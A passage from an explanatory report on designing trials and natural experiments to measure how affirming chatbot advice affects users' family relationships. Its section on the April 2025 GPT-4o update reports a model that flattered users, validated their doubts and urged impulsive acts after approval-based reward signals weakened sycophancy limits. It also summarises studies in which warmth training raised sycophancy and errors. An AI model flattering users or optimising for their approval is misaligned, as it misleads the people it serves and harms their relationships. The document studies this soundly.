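Here m is the number of people measured in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between members' outcomes. For couples, this is 1 + (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.5. For towns, it is 1 + 999 × 0.01 ≈ 11, even though the correlation is tiny. The study would need 69 towns per condition. Measuring more people in each town would barely help, because with a correlation of 0.01 no town can provide more information than 100 unrelated people. Researchers may still accept the larger sample to capture spillovers.

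Several conversations with the same user also form a cluster. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment that seemed to need one week when they treated each user's visits as independent, but four weeks when they accounted for the correlation between those visits.

Random dropout only reduces precision, which recruiting more people can restore. Uneven dropout is worse because it can bias the result by the same amount however many people are recruited. Suppose 20% of one group leaves and 21% of the other, and the extra 1% would have scored half a standard deviation below average. Losing them raises their group's average by about 0.006 standard deviations, which is more than the 0.005 effect in the dilution example.

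### Reading a result of "no difference"

After a null result, the confidence interval shows which effects remain plausible. An equivalence test checks whether the study can reject every effect large enough to matter.

Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest effect they would care about, which sets an upper and a lower limit. They then test whether the true effect is below the upper limit and, separately, whether it is above the lower one. At the 5% level, both tests succeed if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits. *Sample Size Justification*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, lists the ability to reject certain effect sizes as one reason for choosing a sample size.

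The table shows four invented results with a margin of 0.05 in either direction.

| People per group | Estimated effect (d) | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.18 | Inconclusive |
| 7,000 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 7,000 | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.12 | The effect is real and large enough to matter |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | The effect is real but too small to matter |

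Neither of the first two results is statistically significant, but only the second is reassuring.

If the true effect is zero, a study needs about 17.1 ÷ margin² people per group for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. That is roughly 6,900 per group for a margin of 0.05 and 685,000 for a margin of 0.005. Ruling out a harm of either size takes slightly more people than detecting one.

Whether a result passes the test depends on the margin. In Kirk and colleagues' trial of relationship-seeking AI, the 95% interval for social health implies a 90% interval of about −0.01 to 0.09. That result passes with a margin of 0.10 but fails with one of 0.05, because a benefit of up to 0.09 is still plausible. Researchers should choose the margin before seeing the data, preferably based on practical consequences. For separations, they could ask how many more a year would justify changing the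 chatbot.

### What advertising shows about small effects

Advertisers have struggled with the same problem. Lewis and Rao's *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013) analysed 25 online experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on advertisements. Most of the campaigns reached more than half a million people, and the researchers could link the advertisements each person was shown to what that person bought.

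A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25% return, it had to raise average sales by 35 cents, from a base of $7. But purchases had a standard deviation of $75, so this healthy return corresponds to an effect of only d = 0.0047. An experiment with 200,000 people would fail to detect any effect 74% of the time, even with a more lenient significance test than the one used above. An experiment with two million people would usually detect one.

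Showing that an advertisement has an effect is easier than showing that it is worth the money. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that seemed to break even might have lost half its budget or made a 50% profit.

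Companies have plenty of data on people who did and didn't see an advertisement, but Lewis and Rao show why comparing the two groups is misleading. If an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each additional customer brings $30 in profit, it breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000. Advertisers target people who are already likely to buy. Lewis and Rao calculate that if those people are 10% more likely to buy even without the advertisement, this difference is 600 times as large as the advertisement's effect. That figure is correct only if 10% means ten percentage points. If it means a rise from 5% to 5.5%, the difference is still 30 times as large as the effect.

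The same could happen in a comparison of five million people who use an affirming chatbot with five million who use a more neutral one. Suppose the advice has no effect, but people with slightly worse relationships prefer the affirming chatbot, so its users score 0.02 standard deviations lower from the start. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.019 to 0.021, and the p-value would be tiny. The estimate would be precise, but it would measure a difference between the people who chose each chatbot. Confidence intervals account for chance but not bias, so a larger sample makes it easier to mistake a small bias for an effect of the advice.

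Even unrelated psychological measures tend to correlate slightly in large datasets. Psychologists call these correlations "crud". *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* (Primbs, Pennington and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that they reach 0.10 in some fields. For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to d = 0.20, the size of the three-week trial's effect on social satisfaction. Random assignment protects the trial from crud, but a survey that found the same difference between users and non-users would be weak evidence that AI advice had an effect.

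Ratings of relationships vary much less, relative to their average, than spending at a single shop, which helps a study of AI advice compared with the advertising example. But an advertiser knows from the price of a campaign how large an effect has to be to matter. Researchers studying AI advice have no equivalent way to set that threshold, because nobody has put a monetary value on an apology that didn't happen.

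### Whether tiny effects matter

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects on individuals can add up to meaningful consequences across hundreds of millions of users. Psychologists disagree about when this kind of argument works.

In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) consider a correlation of 0.05, equivalent to d = 0.10, very small for explaining a single event but potentially important if its consequences build up. They give the example of baseball, where a player's skill correlates only about 0.06 with the result of one turn at bat but matters a great deal over the roughly 550 turns in a season. They also imagine someone who comes home exhausted from a job she dislikes and is slightly more likely to be short-tempered with her spouse. They suggest that the marriage may suffer after about two years of such evenings.

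Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) also argue in *Small Effects* that complex behaviour, like inherited traits, probably has a great many causes, so each cause should have only a small effect. They add that journals that demand large effects will publish exaggerated ones and overlook those most likely to be real.

Primbs and colleagues reply that researchers must show that an effect accumulates, or at least give a testable explanation of how it could. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues note that outside a study an effect can grow through repetition or spread from one person to another, but it can also weaken as people get used to the influence, resist it, or return to their usual state. They found that 31 of the 48 articles citing Götz and colleagues did so to justify the importance of an effect, and that none of the 48 considered arguments against its importance.

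The effects of affirming advice might accumulate over time, but this has not been established. A woman who asks about her family once a week would need more than ten years to receive 550 replies, and her friends might counteract the chatbot's influence between replies. But a single reply could also set off a chain of events, for example if it leads her to send an angry message and her sister stops speaking to her. Researchers could test for accumulation by measuring the same people after one, six and twelve months and checking whether the difference between the groups grows.

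Adding up effects across people requires no such process, but it only makes sense for outcomes that can be counted. If one additional person in 1,000 separates, then 100,000 additional people out of 100 million do. But if 100 million people rate their social lives 0.005 standard deviations lower on average, it is unclear whether the change is too small for anyone to notice or a few people have lost a close friend and the rest are unaffected.

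Primbs and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the psychologist Christopher Ferguson. A bulletproof vest has a large effect on the risk of death among people who get shot, but a very small average effect in a study that includes millions of people who never do. They add that psychologists seldom study samples in which most people could not benefit, so this usually doesn't explain small effects in psychology. A study of all chatbot users is an exception, because most of them never ask about a relationship. An average effect of 0.005 could come from a moderate effect on one user in 40 or a negligible effect on everyone. Researchers can tell which by reporting results separately for people who asked about a relationship.

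## Randomising users inside a chatbot service

A trial with tens of thousands of participants is beyond most universities, but a large chatbot company could run one. Unlike researchers with a browser extension, it could change the advice people get on their phones as well as their computers. No company appears to have published such a trial of affirmation, but one could work like this:

1. The company invites adult users who have not yet asked it for personal advice. The invitation explains that participants will get one of several styles of advice for a year and can leave at any time.
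2. Each participant may name a partner, relative or friend, who gets a separate invitation. Everyone who joins answers a first survey in private.
3. When a participant first asks about a relationship, the company randomly assigns their account to one version of the chatbot. They keep that version for a year on all their devices.
4. Every month, graders who do not know which version wrote which reply check that the versions still differ in affirmation and in little else.
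5. Researchers survey participants and the people they named after one, six and twelve months, including participants who have stopped using the chatbot.
6. After a year, all participants move to the same version. A final survey three months later shows whether any difference has lasted.

Because participants are new to asking for personal advice, the trial measures the effects of introducing affirming advice but not the effects of a company removing it.

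Detecting an effect of d = 0.05 among people who ask about relationships requires about 7,800 of them per version, or 23,400 for three versions, if a fifth drop out. If one participant in ten asks about a relationship during the year, 234,000 people have to join. If 5% of invited users accept, the company has to invite about 4.7 million, or 0.4% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

Two versions would give the most precise estimate for a given number of people, but they could not show whether half as much extra affirmation has half the effect. A middle version is worth including because Kirk and colleagues found that attachment to a relationship-seeking AI peaked at a moderate setting. Adding more versions requires many more people. If the effect is proportional to exposure, neighbouring versions in a three-version trial differ by d = 0.025, and distinguishing them takes about 25,000 people per version.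 With five versions, the difference is 0.0125, and distinguishing them takes about 100,000 people per version.

The most affirming version in the trial should be the one the company already offers, so that no user receives more affirmation than they would have otherwise.

### Changing affirmation and nothing else

It is easy to make a chatbot affirm fewer people, but it should stop affirming only those who were in the wrong. Suppose again that 100 women describe quarrels with their sisters, and that independent judges think 50 of the women were right. The table uses invented numbers to compare the usual chatbot with two possible replacements.

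| Women told they were right | Usual chatbot | Balanced version | Version that agrees less with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 50 the judges consider right | 45 | 45 | 32 |
| Of the 50 the judges consider wrong | 25 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 70 | 50 | 50 |

Both replacements endorse 50 women, so the overall endorsement rate cannot distinguish them. But the last version withdraws deserved support from 13 women, some of whom may have relatives who mistreat them. If that version led to more apologies, some of the apologies would be unwarranted.

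Making a model less affirming can also make it agree less with true statements. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) recorded a small Llama model's internal activity when it agreed and when it disagreed with users, then added the average difference to that activity to push the model towards disagreement. On topics where the model had agreed with two opposite opinions, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats", agreement fell by 89%. But agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 14%. A test that used only false or doubtful statements would have missed this second drop.

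More selective changes may be possible. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found separate directions in models' internal activity for agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true ones and praising the user. They could increase or reduce each behaviour with little effect on the others. The results may differ partly because Buchan's direction came from agreement in general, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues separated true claims from false ones. But they mainly used arithmetic and simple facts, and deserved and undeserved agreement are much harder to label in family quarrels.

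Making a model warmer can also make it less accurate and more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to write more warmly. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed in most of the models, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the extra errors. The friendliness setting in Kirk and colleagues' trial had a similar side effect. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at the coldest setting they tested to 89% at the warmest.

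These studies changed warmth and found that sycophancy changed too. They do not show that reducing affirmation makes a chatbot colder, but a company would have to check whether it does. If the balanced version sounded colder, users might confide in it less or go back to their friends, and researchers could mistake this for an effect of reduced affirmation.

In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues gave all versions of the AI the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. They checked the versions with standard tests beforehand, had a language model grade real conversations from the trial, and asked participants how validating or challenging their AI had been. A company trial should repeat the grading of conversations every month. It should also require the versions to be similar in warmth, accuracy and response length, within margins set in advance.

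If the company cannot separate warmth from affirmation, it can vary both. It would give a quarter of participants each of four versions: warm and affirming, warm and balanced, cool and affirming, and cool and balanced. Every participant contributes to both comparisons, so estimating the two average effects takes no more people than estimating one. Cheng and colleagues used this approach in a written experiment.

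The company also has to stop users from undoing their assignment. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the AI partway through a conversation to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. These requests shifted the AI's friendliness score by about four points on a ten-point scale when written instructions controlled its style, but by less than a quarter of a point when the researchers altered the model's internal activity instead. A company can alter its own models this way, but outside researchers can do so only with models that developers have released.

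### Measuring slow changes

Technology companies already run experiments for months or years. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured whether people gradually learn to ignore advertisements. This was hard because showing more ads also changes clicks immediately, and the immediate effect varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine. That variation can be larger than the slow change in habits the researchers wanted to measure.

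They solved this by keeping people in the same group for about three months and then showing both groups identical ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had experienced earlier. The chatbot trial ends the same way, by moving everyone to the balanced version. Suppose that before the switch, people with the affirming version make 46 first moves per 100 quarrels and people with the balanced version make 50. If the figures are 48 and 50 afterwards, half of the difference has outlasted the affirming advice. The last survey takes place three months after the switch, to give people time to get used to balanced replies.

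Google also tracked the change as it happened. Each day, a new random group received the treatment for that day only. Researchers compared this group with people who had received it for months, so both groups saw the same ads that day but had different histories. A chatbot company could likewise give some participants affirming advice in just one randomly chosen conversation. If people who have been affirmed for six months then respond differently from people affirmed for the first time, the effect has either accumulated or worn off.

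After each of ten changes to Google's ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If the effects of affirmation followed such a curve and half the eventual change appeared within two months, 88% would appear within six months and 98% within a year. But estrangement may not be gradual. Two sisters can remain on good terms for three years and then stop speaking after one quarrel about their mother's care.

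Google's studies led it to show about 50% fewer ads on its mobile search pages over two years, although short tests might have suggested that more ads would bring in more money. It is encouraging that a company acted on long-term evidence, but Google also had a commercial reason to do so, because users who learn to ignore ads stop clicking on them. A chatbot company may have no such reason to act if its advice harms users' relationships, for example when two sisters stop speaking.

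Much longer experiments are possible. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) studied a Facebook experiment that had run for nine years, in which a random group of users saw no ads in their news feeds. Among 53,083 users, they found no significant difference in how much those with and without ads valued Facebook. The ad-free group was a holdout from Facebook's testing system. Collis explains in a presentation of the research that platforms keep such groups to measure the combined effect of many changes.

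In a chatbot holdout, the company should update everyone's chatbot at the same time and hold only the level of affirmation constant for the holdout group. If that group stayed on an old model, then after two years its chatbot would also be worse at coding, arithmetic and other tasks, and any difference between the groups could come from its weaker abilities.

### Predicting later outcomes from early ones

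Even a year is short for a family relationship, and a company may replace its model several times before a longer trial ends. Researchers would therefore like to predict later outcomes from early ones. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with two datasets. The first comes from an experiment that records early outcomes, called surrogates, but not the later outcome. The second follows other people long enough to record both, and need not include the treatment.

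Researchers use the second dataset to predict the later outcome from the surrogates, then apply the prediction to everyone in the experiment. The difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect. In the simplest case:

long-term effect = (effect on surrogate 1 × its weight) + (effect on surrogate 2 × its weight) + …

Suppose affirming advice lowers the share of users who make a first move by 4 percentage points, and lowers closeness to the sister by 0.1 on a seven-point scale. In a separate study of sisters, a first move predicts a chance of being in touch three years later that is 10 percentage points higher, and each point of closeness predicts a chance that is 5 percentage points higher. The estimated effect on contact after three years is then (−0.04 × 10) + (−0.1 × 5) = −0.9 percentage points, or nine fewer pairs of sisters in touch per thousand.

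The estimate is correct only under three assumptions:

- Nothing that affects the outcomes also affects who gets which advice, apart from characteristics the researchers adjust for. Random assignment ensures this.
- The advice affects the later outcome only through the surrogates.
- Surrogates predict the later outcome equally well in both datasets.

The second assumption is doubtful. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, affirmed participants became more inclined to take personal problems to AI instead of friends and family. If that habit slowly weakens a relationship, a calculation based on first moves and closeness could miss the damage. The third assumption could fail because a sister who rings on her own initiative may be keener to make up than one who rings because a chatbot suggested it. A call prompted by a chatbot may therefore predict less about the next three years.

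Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and tried to estimate them from early results there and data from three other sites. Six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data gave estimates close to the programme's effects over nine years. For employment, the standard errors were also 35% smaller than those based on the actual long-term results.

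That success depended on having nine years of data to check the predictions against. Athey and colleagues propose building a "library" of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies. Nobody has such a library for the effects of AI advice on relationships, so at least one trial would have to run for years before shorter ones could rely on its early measures.

Job training also ends, while people may keep asking a chatbot for advice indefinitely. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that earlier surrogate methods estimate the long-term effects of short treatments, and proposes a framework for treatments that continue. Surrogates from a one-month trial might predict how one month of affirmation affects a family three years later, but they would not by themselves predict the effect of three years of affirmation.

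### The GPT-4o update

A poor surrogate can make a harmful change look like an improvement. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

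| Test before release | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model behaved well in conversation | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
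| Sycophancy evaluation | None in the release process | None |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but had not made it an explicit part of the experts' testing. Some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. The company chose to follow the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

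OpenAI published two accounts within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, change its training and instructions to discourage sycophancy, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of personalities. In the second, on 2 May, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase, gave more weight to experts' impressions, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

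This failure came from measuring approval, not from random assignment. An A/B test can accurately measure how much people like a new version without measuring whether it is good for them. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the affirming chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality than the critical chatbot's, although they came away less willing to make amends. If affirmation raises approval whether it helps or harms, approval ratings cannot distinguish the two. Also, only the user can give a thumbs-up, so the sister's view of the advice is not recorded.

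Waiting longer before asking for approval may not solve the problem. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people initially rated relationship-seeking AI 11 points out of 100 more engaging than colder AI, but the advantage shrank to 4 points over 20 sessions. For that kind of friendliness, long-term satisfaction would be a better guide than first impressions. Affirmation may not lose its appeal in the same way, however, so a company that optimised for long-term satisfaction could still produce a chatbot that affirms too much.

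The update was also unusually easy to catch, because the flattery was obvious enough to cause complaints. A company that raised its chatbot's endorsement rate by one percentage point in each of ten updates might receive no complaints. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000 graded answers per version, so each update would probably pass a routine test. Detecting the full rise from 50% to 60% takes fewer than 400 per version. Companies should therefore compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with the previous one.

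### When advice affects other people

Both people in a quarrel may ask the same chatbot about it. If the chatbot tells both that they were right, as often happened in the both-sides tests, each may wait for the other to apologise.

Parikh and colleagues recommend measuring spillovers like this with methods that account for social networks. One is two-stage randomisation, in which researchers first randomly set the share of people in each region or network who will get the affirming version, then randomly choose those people.

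Suppose 20% of users in some regions and 80% in others get the affirming version, and the rest get the balanced one. The table shows invented numbers of first moves per 100 quarrels.

| Region | Users with the affirming version | Users with the balanced version | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% affirming | 47 | 49 | 48.6 |
| 80% affirming | 43 | 45 | 43.4 |

The four averages for the two versions give all three effects:

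- direct effect = 47 − 49 = −2 in the first kind of region, and 43 − 45 = −2 in the second
- spillover on people with the balanced version = 45 − 49 = −4
- total effect of raising the share from 20% to 80% = 43.4 − 48.6 = −5.2

An ordinary A/B test would give half the users in every region each version. If spillover grows evenly with the share of affirmed users, the affirming group would make 45 first moves per 100 quarrels and the balanced group 47, an estimated effect of −2. A company might then calculate that giving the affirming version to another 60% of users would reduce first moves by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per 100 quarrels. The real loss would be 5.2, more than four times as large. The test misses most of it because other people's affirming advice has affected both groups, and recruiting more participants would not correct this.

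Requiring consent makes the regional design difficult. Suppose only 5% of users in each region join the trial, and the rest keep the company's usual affirming version. If the company assigns that version to 20% of participants in some regions and 80% in others, its share among all users will be 96% in the first group of regions and 99% in the second. If a 60-point difference produces a spillover of 4 first moves per 100 quarrels, this 3-point difference would produce a spillover of 0.2. To measure spillover by comparing regions, the company would have to change the chatbot for people who had not agreed to take part.

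Couples and families are more practical to randomise because everyone in the group can consent. Researchers would first randomly decide whether neither partner, one partner or both partners in each couple get the affirming version. Where only one partner gets it, they would then choose that partner at random. Suppose 60 of every 100 quarrels end within a week when both partners have the balanced version, 57 when one has the affirming version, and 48 when both do. Three fewer quarrels would then end within a week when one partner is affirmed and twelve fewer when both are, perhaps because neither is willing to go first.

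If a trial randomised these partners separately, half the people in each group would have a partner using the affirming version. People using the affirming version themselves would make up after an average of 52.5 out of every 100 quarrels, and people using the balanced version after 58.5. The measured loss would be six reconciliations per 100 quarrels, half the loss that occurs when both partners use the affirming version.

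Couples who join a study together may get on better than most, and partners who compare their replies may discover they have different versions. The design also misses effects on friends, parents and children, but it could show whether spillover within couples is large enough to justify a regional trial.

### Consent and independent oversight

The dispute over Facebook's emotional contagion experiment is reason enough not to treat accepting a chatbot's terms of use as consent to a trial. The invitation can say that the versions differ in how they respond to personal conflicts without revealing which one a participant will get. Participants should learn the trial's full purpose when it ends. They should be able to leave at any time, choose which version to use afterwards, and have their conversations deleted from the study.

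The woman in the babysitting quarrel can agree to all this for herself, but not for her sister. Researchers can ask the sister for consent before surveying her. Protecting her privacy is harder, because the woman's messages may describe the sister's health, money or marriage. Graders should work from copies without names or identifying details, and researchers should not use the messages to build a record about the sister.

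Researchers cannot get consent from everyone whom the advice might affect. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. Asking the sister for consent afterwards would reveal that the woman had discussed the quarrel with a chatbot, and might make the quarrel worse. Inviting relatives before any quarrel avoids this, but some will decline and others will never receive an invitation. Excluding every participant with a relative who has not consented would leave almost nobody in the trial.

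Companies already change the advice everyone receives without asking users' relatives, which is one argument for going ahead. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users when it released the GPT-4o update, so it could have affected far more people than any trial would. If no participant gets more affirmation than the usual chatbot provides, relatives of those who get the usual version face no added risk. But common company practice isn't necessarily acceptable as research, and the balanced version has its own risks, since it might encourage someone to return to a violent partner. The company should therefore give every participant who mentions violence, threats or fear the same separately tested response, whichever version they were assigned.

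Kirk and colleagues' trial had some useful safeguards. A university ethics committee approved it, and it passed a review at the UK AI Security Institute. Participants received educational material every week and had a "Report Harm" button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers. They used the button only for technical problems, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. These results are reassuring about distress that participants notice, but someone who feels pleasantly certain that she was right has no reason to press the button. A trial of affirmation also needs a way for the other person in the dispute to report harm.

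An independent board should monitor the results while the trial runs. It might include a statistician, a specialist in domestic abuse and someone who represents participants' relatives. Only the board would see the results for each version, so the company could not quietly adjust the losing version or end the trial when the results became embarrassing.

The board needs stopping rules before the trial begins. If it tested the main outcome at the usual 5% level five times, at even intervals, it would have about a 14% chance of finding a difference by chance at least once. It should therefore require much stronger evidence at the early checks. For violence or self-harm, it makes sense to stop on weaker evidence, because stopping a harmless trial is a smaller mistake than continuing a dangerous one.

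Stopping rules cannot catch every harm. With 10,000 people per version and a yearly separation rate of 2%, the board would expect about 200 separations in each group over a year. Chance could easily produce a difference of 30, so the board could not tell if one version had caused 20 extra separations. The board should also read individual reports of serious harm, which may reveal a dangerous reply long before the totals clearly differ.

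If the board concludes that the usual chatbot is doing serious harm, stopping the trial would protect only the participants assigned to that chatbot. Users outside the trial would still get the same advice. Before the trial begins, the company should therefore agree to publish the results whatever they are, and state which findings would lead it to change the chatbot for all users.

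## Using model updates, bans and outages as natural experiments

The advice people get often changes because a company updates its model, a regulator blocks a chatbot, or a service fails for an evening. Researchers can use such a change as a natural experiment. They don't need the company's cooperation, and they can study everyone the change reaches, including users' relatives who never use a chatbot themselves. But because people weren't assigned at random, researchers have to find a comparison group and argue that it shows what would have happened without the change.

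### Difference-in-differences

Suppose an update in March makes chatbot A less affirming, while chatbot B stays the same. Researchers survey each chatbot's users before and after the update and count how many made the first move to end a family quarrel.

| First moves per 100 quarrels | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of chatbot A | 44 | 49 | +5 |
| Users of chatbot B | 50 | 52 | +2 |

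difference-in-differences = (49 − 44) − (52 − 50) = +3

Looking only at chatbot A's users would suggest an effect of 5, but chatbot B's users also made more first moves, perhaps because of a family holiday. Comparing the two groups only after the update would suggest that less affirming advice *reduces* first moves by 3, because chatbot A's users made fewer to begin with. Subtracting the change among chatbot B's users from the change among chatbot A's users removes both errors.

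The estimate of 3 is right only if chatbot A's users would also have gained 2 without the update. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can test it directly, but earlier surveys can make it more or less believable. Suppose the three surveys before the update found 38, 41 and 44 first moves among chatbot A's users, and 46, 48 and 50 among chatbot B's. Chatbot A's users were already catching up by one per survey, so the update probably added 2, not 3. Researchers can also repeat the calculation for a date when nothing happened, or for an outcome the update should not affect, such as satisfaction with one's commute. Both results should be close to zero.

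Whether the assumption holds also depends on how researchers measure change. Suppose the share of people who cut off a relative rises from 1% to 2% among chatbot B's users and from 3% to 4% among chatbot A's. Both shares rose by one percentage point, so the standard calculation finds no effect. But if both shares would have doubled without the update, chatbot A's would have reached 6%, so the update prevented a third of those estrangements. The choice of measure matters less when the two groups start at similar levels.

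### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The best-known study of this kind concerns Facebook, which opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in stages before admitting the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched Facebook's opening dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey from 2000 to 2008. It compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just gained Facebook with changes at colleges that did not have it yet.

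Facebook's arrival at a college worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.15 based on the standard error. The researchers equate this to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. They found no sign that the colleges' trends had diverged beforehand. They also compared students at the same college in the same survey who had had Facebook for different lengths of time, and those with longer access had worse mental health. This second comparison does not require parallel trends between colleges.

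About 85% of students joined Facebook, and the estimate includes any effect on non-users who lived among them. A study of affirming advice would also need to include effects on non-users, such as the sister in the babysitting quarrel. But the health survey did not record who used Facebook, so Braghieri and colleagues could not separate the effect on users from the effect on non-users.

Dean Eckles, who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, raised several objections in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). Facebook opened first at elite universities, so the study relies heavily on comparing students at places like Harvard with students at community colleges. Students at the first group of colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect. The estimate is no longer statistically significant if either the first or the last group is dropped. Dropping the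 first group lowers it to 0.059, although that decrease could be due to chance.

Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first colleges could understate the average effect, because students there had Facebook the longest. Eckles accepts this, but he mainly questions whether Facebook caused the difference at all. Comparing students within the same college partly addresses this concern. The study is still reasonable evidence of harm, but weaker than its very large sample suggests.

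The main analysis was also less precise than its sample size suggests. It used about 360,000 responses, but its standard error implies that it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.09 or more. A trial that randomised the same number of individuals could detect an effect of 0.009. As in a trial that randomises towns, the number of groups matters more than the number of people. A chatbot update is worse, because it usually reaches all of a product's users at once. Comparing two chatbots gives only two groups, and even a survey of millions of people could not show whether a difference between them came from the update or from something else that affected chatbot B's users that spring.

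### Events that have changed AI advice

Several past events could serve as natural experiments, and new models provide more of them every few months.

| Event | Who it affected | How long it lasted | Possible comparison | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, 2023 | People in Italy | About four weeks | People in France, Austria or Portugal | People lost ChatGPT's help with everything |
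| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT users worldwide | A few days | People who asked for advice shortly before | Use of memory; news coverage |
| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | ChatGPT users, especially those who did not pay | Briefly for paying users | Paying users | A new model with different abilities and manner |
| Outages | Users of one service | Usually hours | The same hours on other days | People lost all the service's help |
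| Less sycophantic new models | Users of the updated product | Until the next update | Users of products that did not change | Abilities, tone, memory and possibly who uses the product |

The Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the ban roughly halved the chance of releasing software on the first two working days of the ban, after which output recovered. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no detectable change.

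Many Italians seem to have got around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, were 20.6 percentage points higher over the first working week, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (2025) also uses the ban, comparing programmers in Italy with those in France or Portugal, and warns that differences between the countries' users could bias the results.

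No study appears to have used Italy's ban to examine relationships, and it would be poorly suited to that purpose. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began. If one Italian adult in 20 used it and a tenth of those users asked for personal advice (both figures are guesses), the ban could have changed the advice of only one adult in 200. The ban also removed ChatGPT's help with everything else, as did the trial in which people gave it up for two weeks.

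The **April 2025 update** is more relevant because it changed how affirming the model was. If one user in 100 asked about a relationship while the update was live, about 5 million people received advice from an unusually flattering model. OpenAI could have compared people who asked about a quarrel that weekend with people who had asked two weeks earlier, surveying each person a month after their conversation. The two groups should have been similar, because the timing of people's quarrels doesn't depend on when a model is updated.

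They would not have been identical, since Easter fell four days before the release began and may also have caused quarrels. The flattery was also much stronger than mild affirmation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users complained it made the model unusable, so some may have discounted the model's advice. No published study appears to have followed these users, and they would now struggle to remember which weekend they asked for advice.

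When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after complaints. Researchers could compare people who were already paying when GPT-4o was removed with people who were not. Comparing those who went back to GPT-4o with those who didn't would be biased, because the people most attached to it would have been the most likely to go back. OpenAI later removed GPT-4o from paid accounts too, so researchers could also check whether any gap between the groups then started to close.

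The published studies of this event examine reactions to the chatbot. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that Reddit posts about changes to AI companions became much more common after GPT-5's release (d = 0.85), while creative posts became rarer (d = −0.69). *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) reports that opinions in roughly the first nine days after the release correlated at 0.78 with the results for the full period, so the long window alone does not explain the shift. Neither result shows whether anyone treated a relative differently. Some users felt that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport, and the distress of losing a familiar chatbot could by itself affect their relationships.

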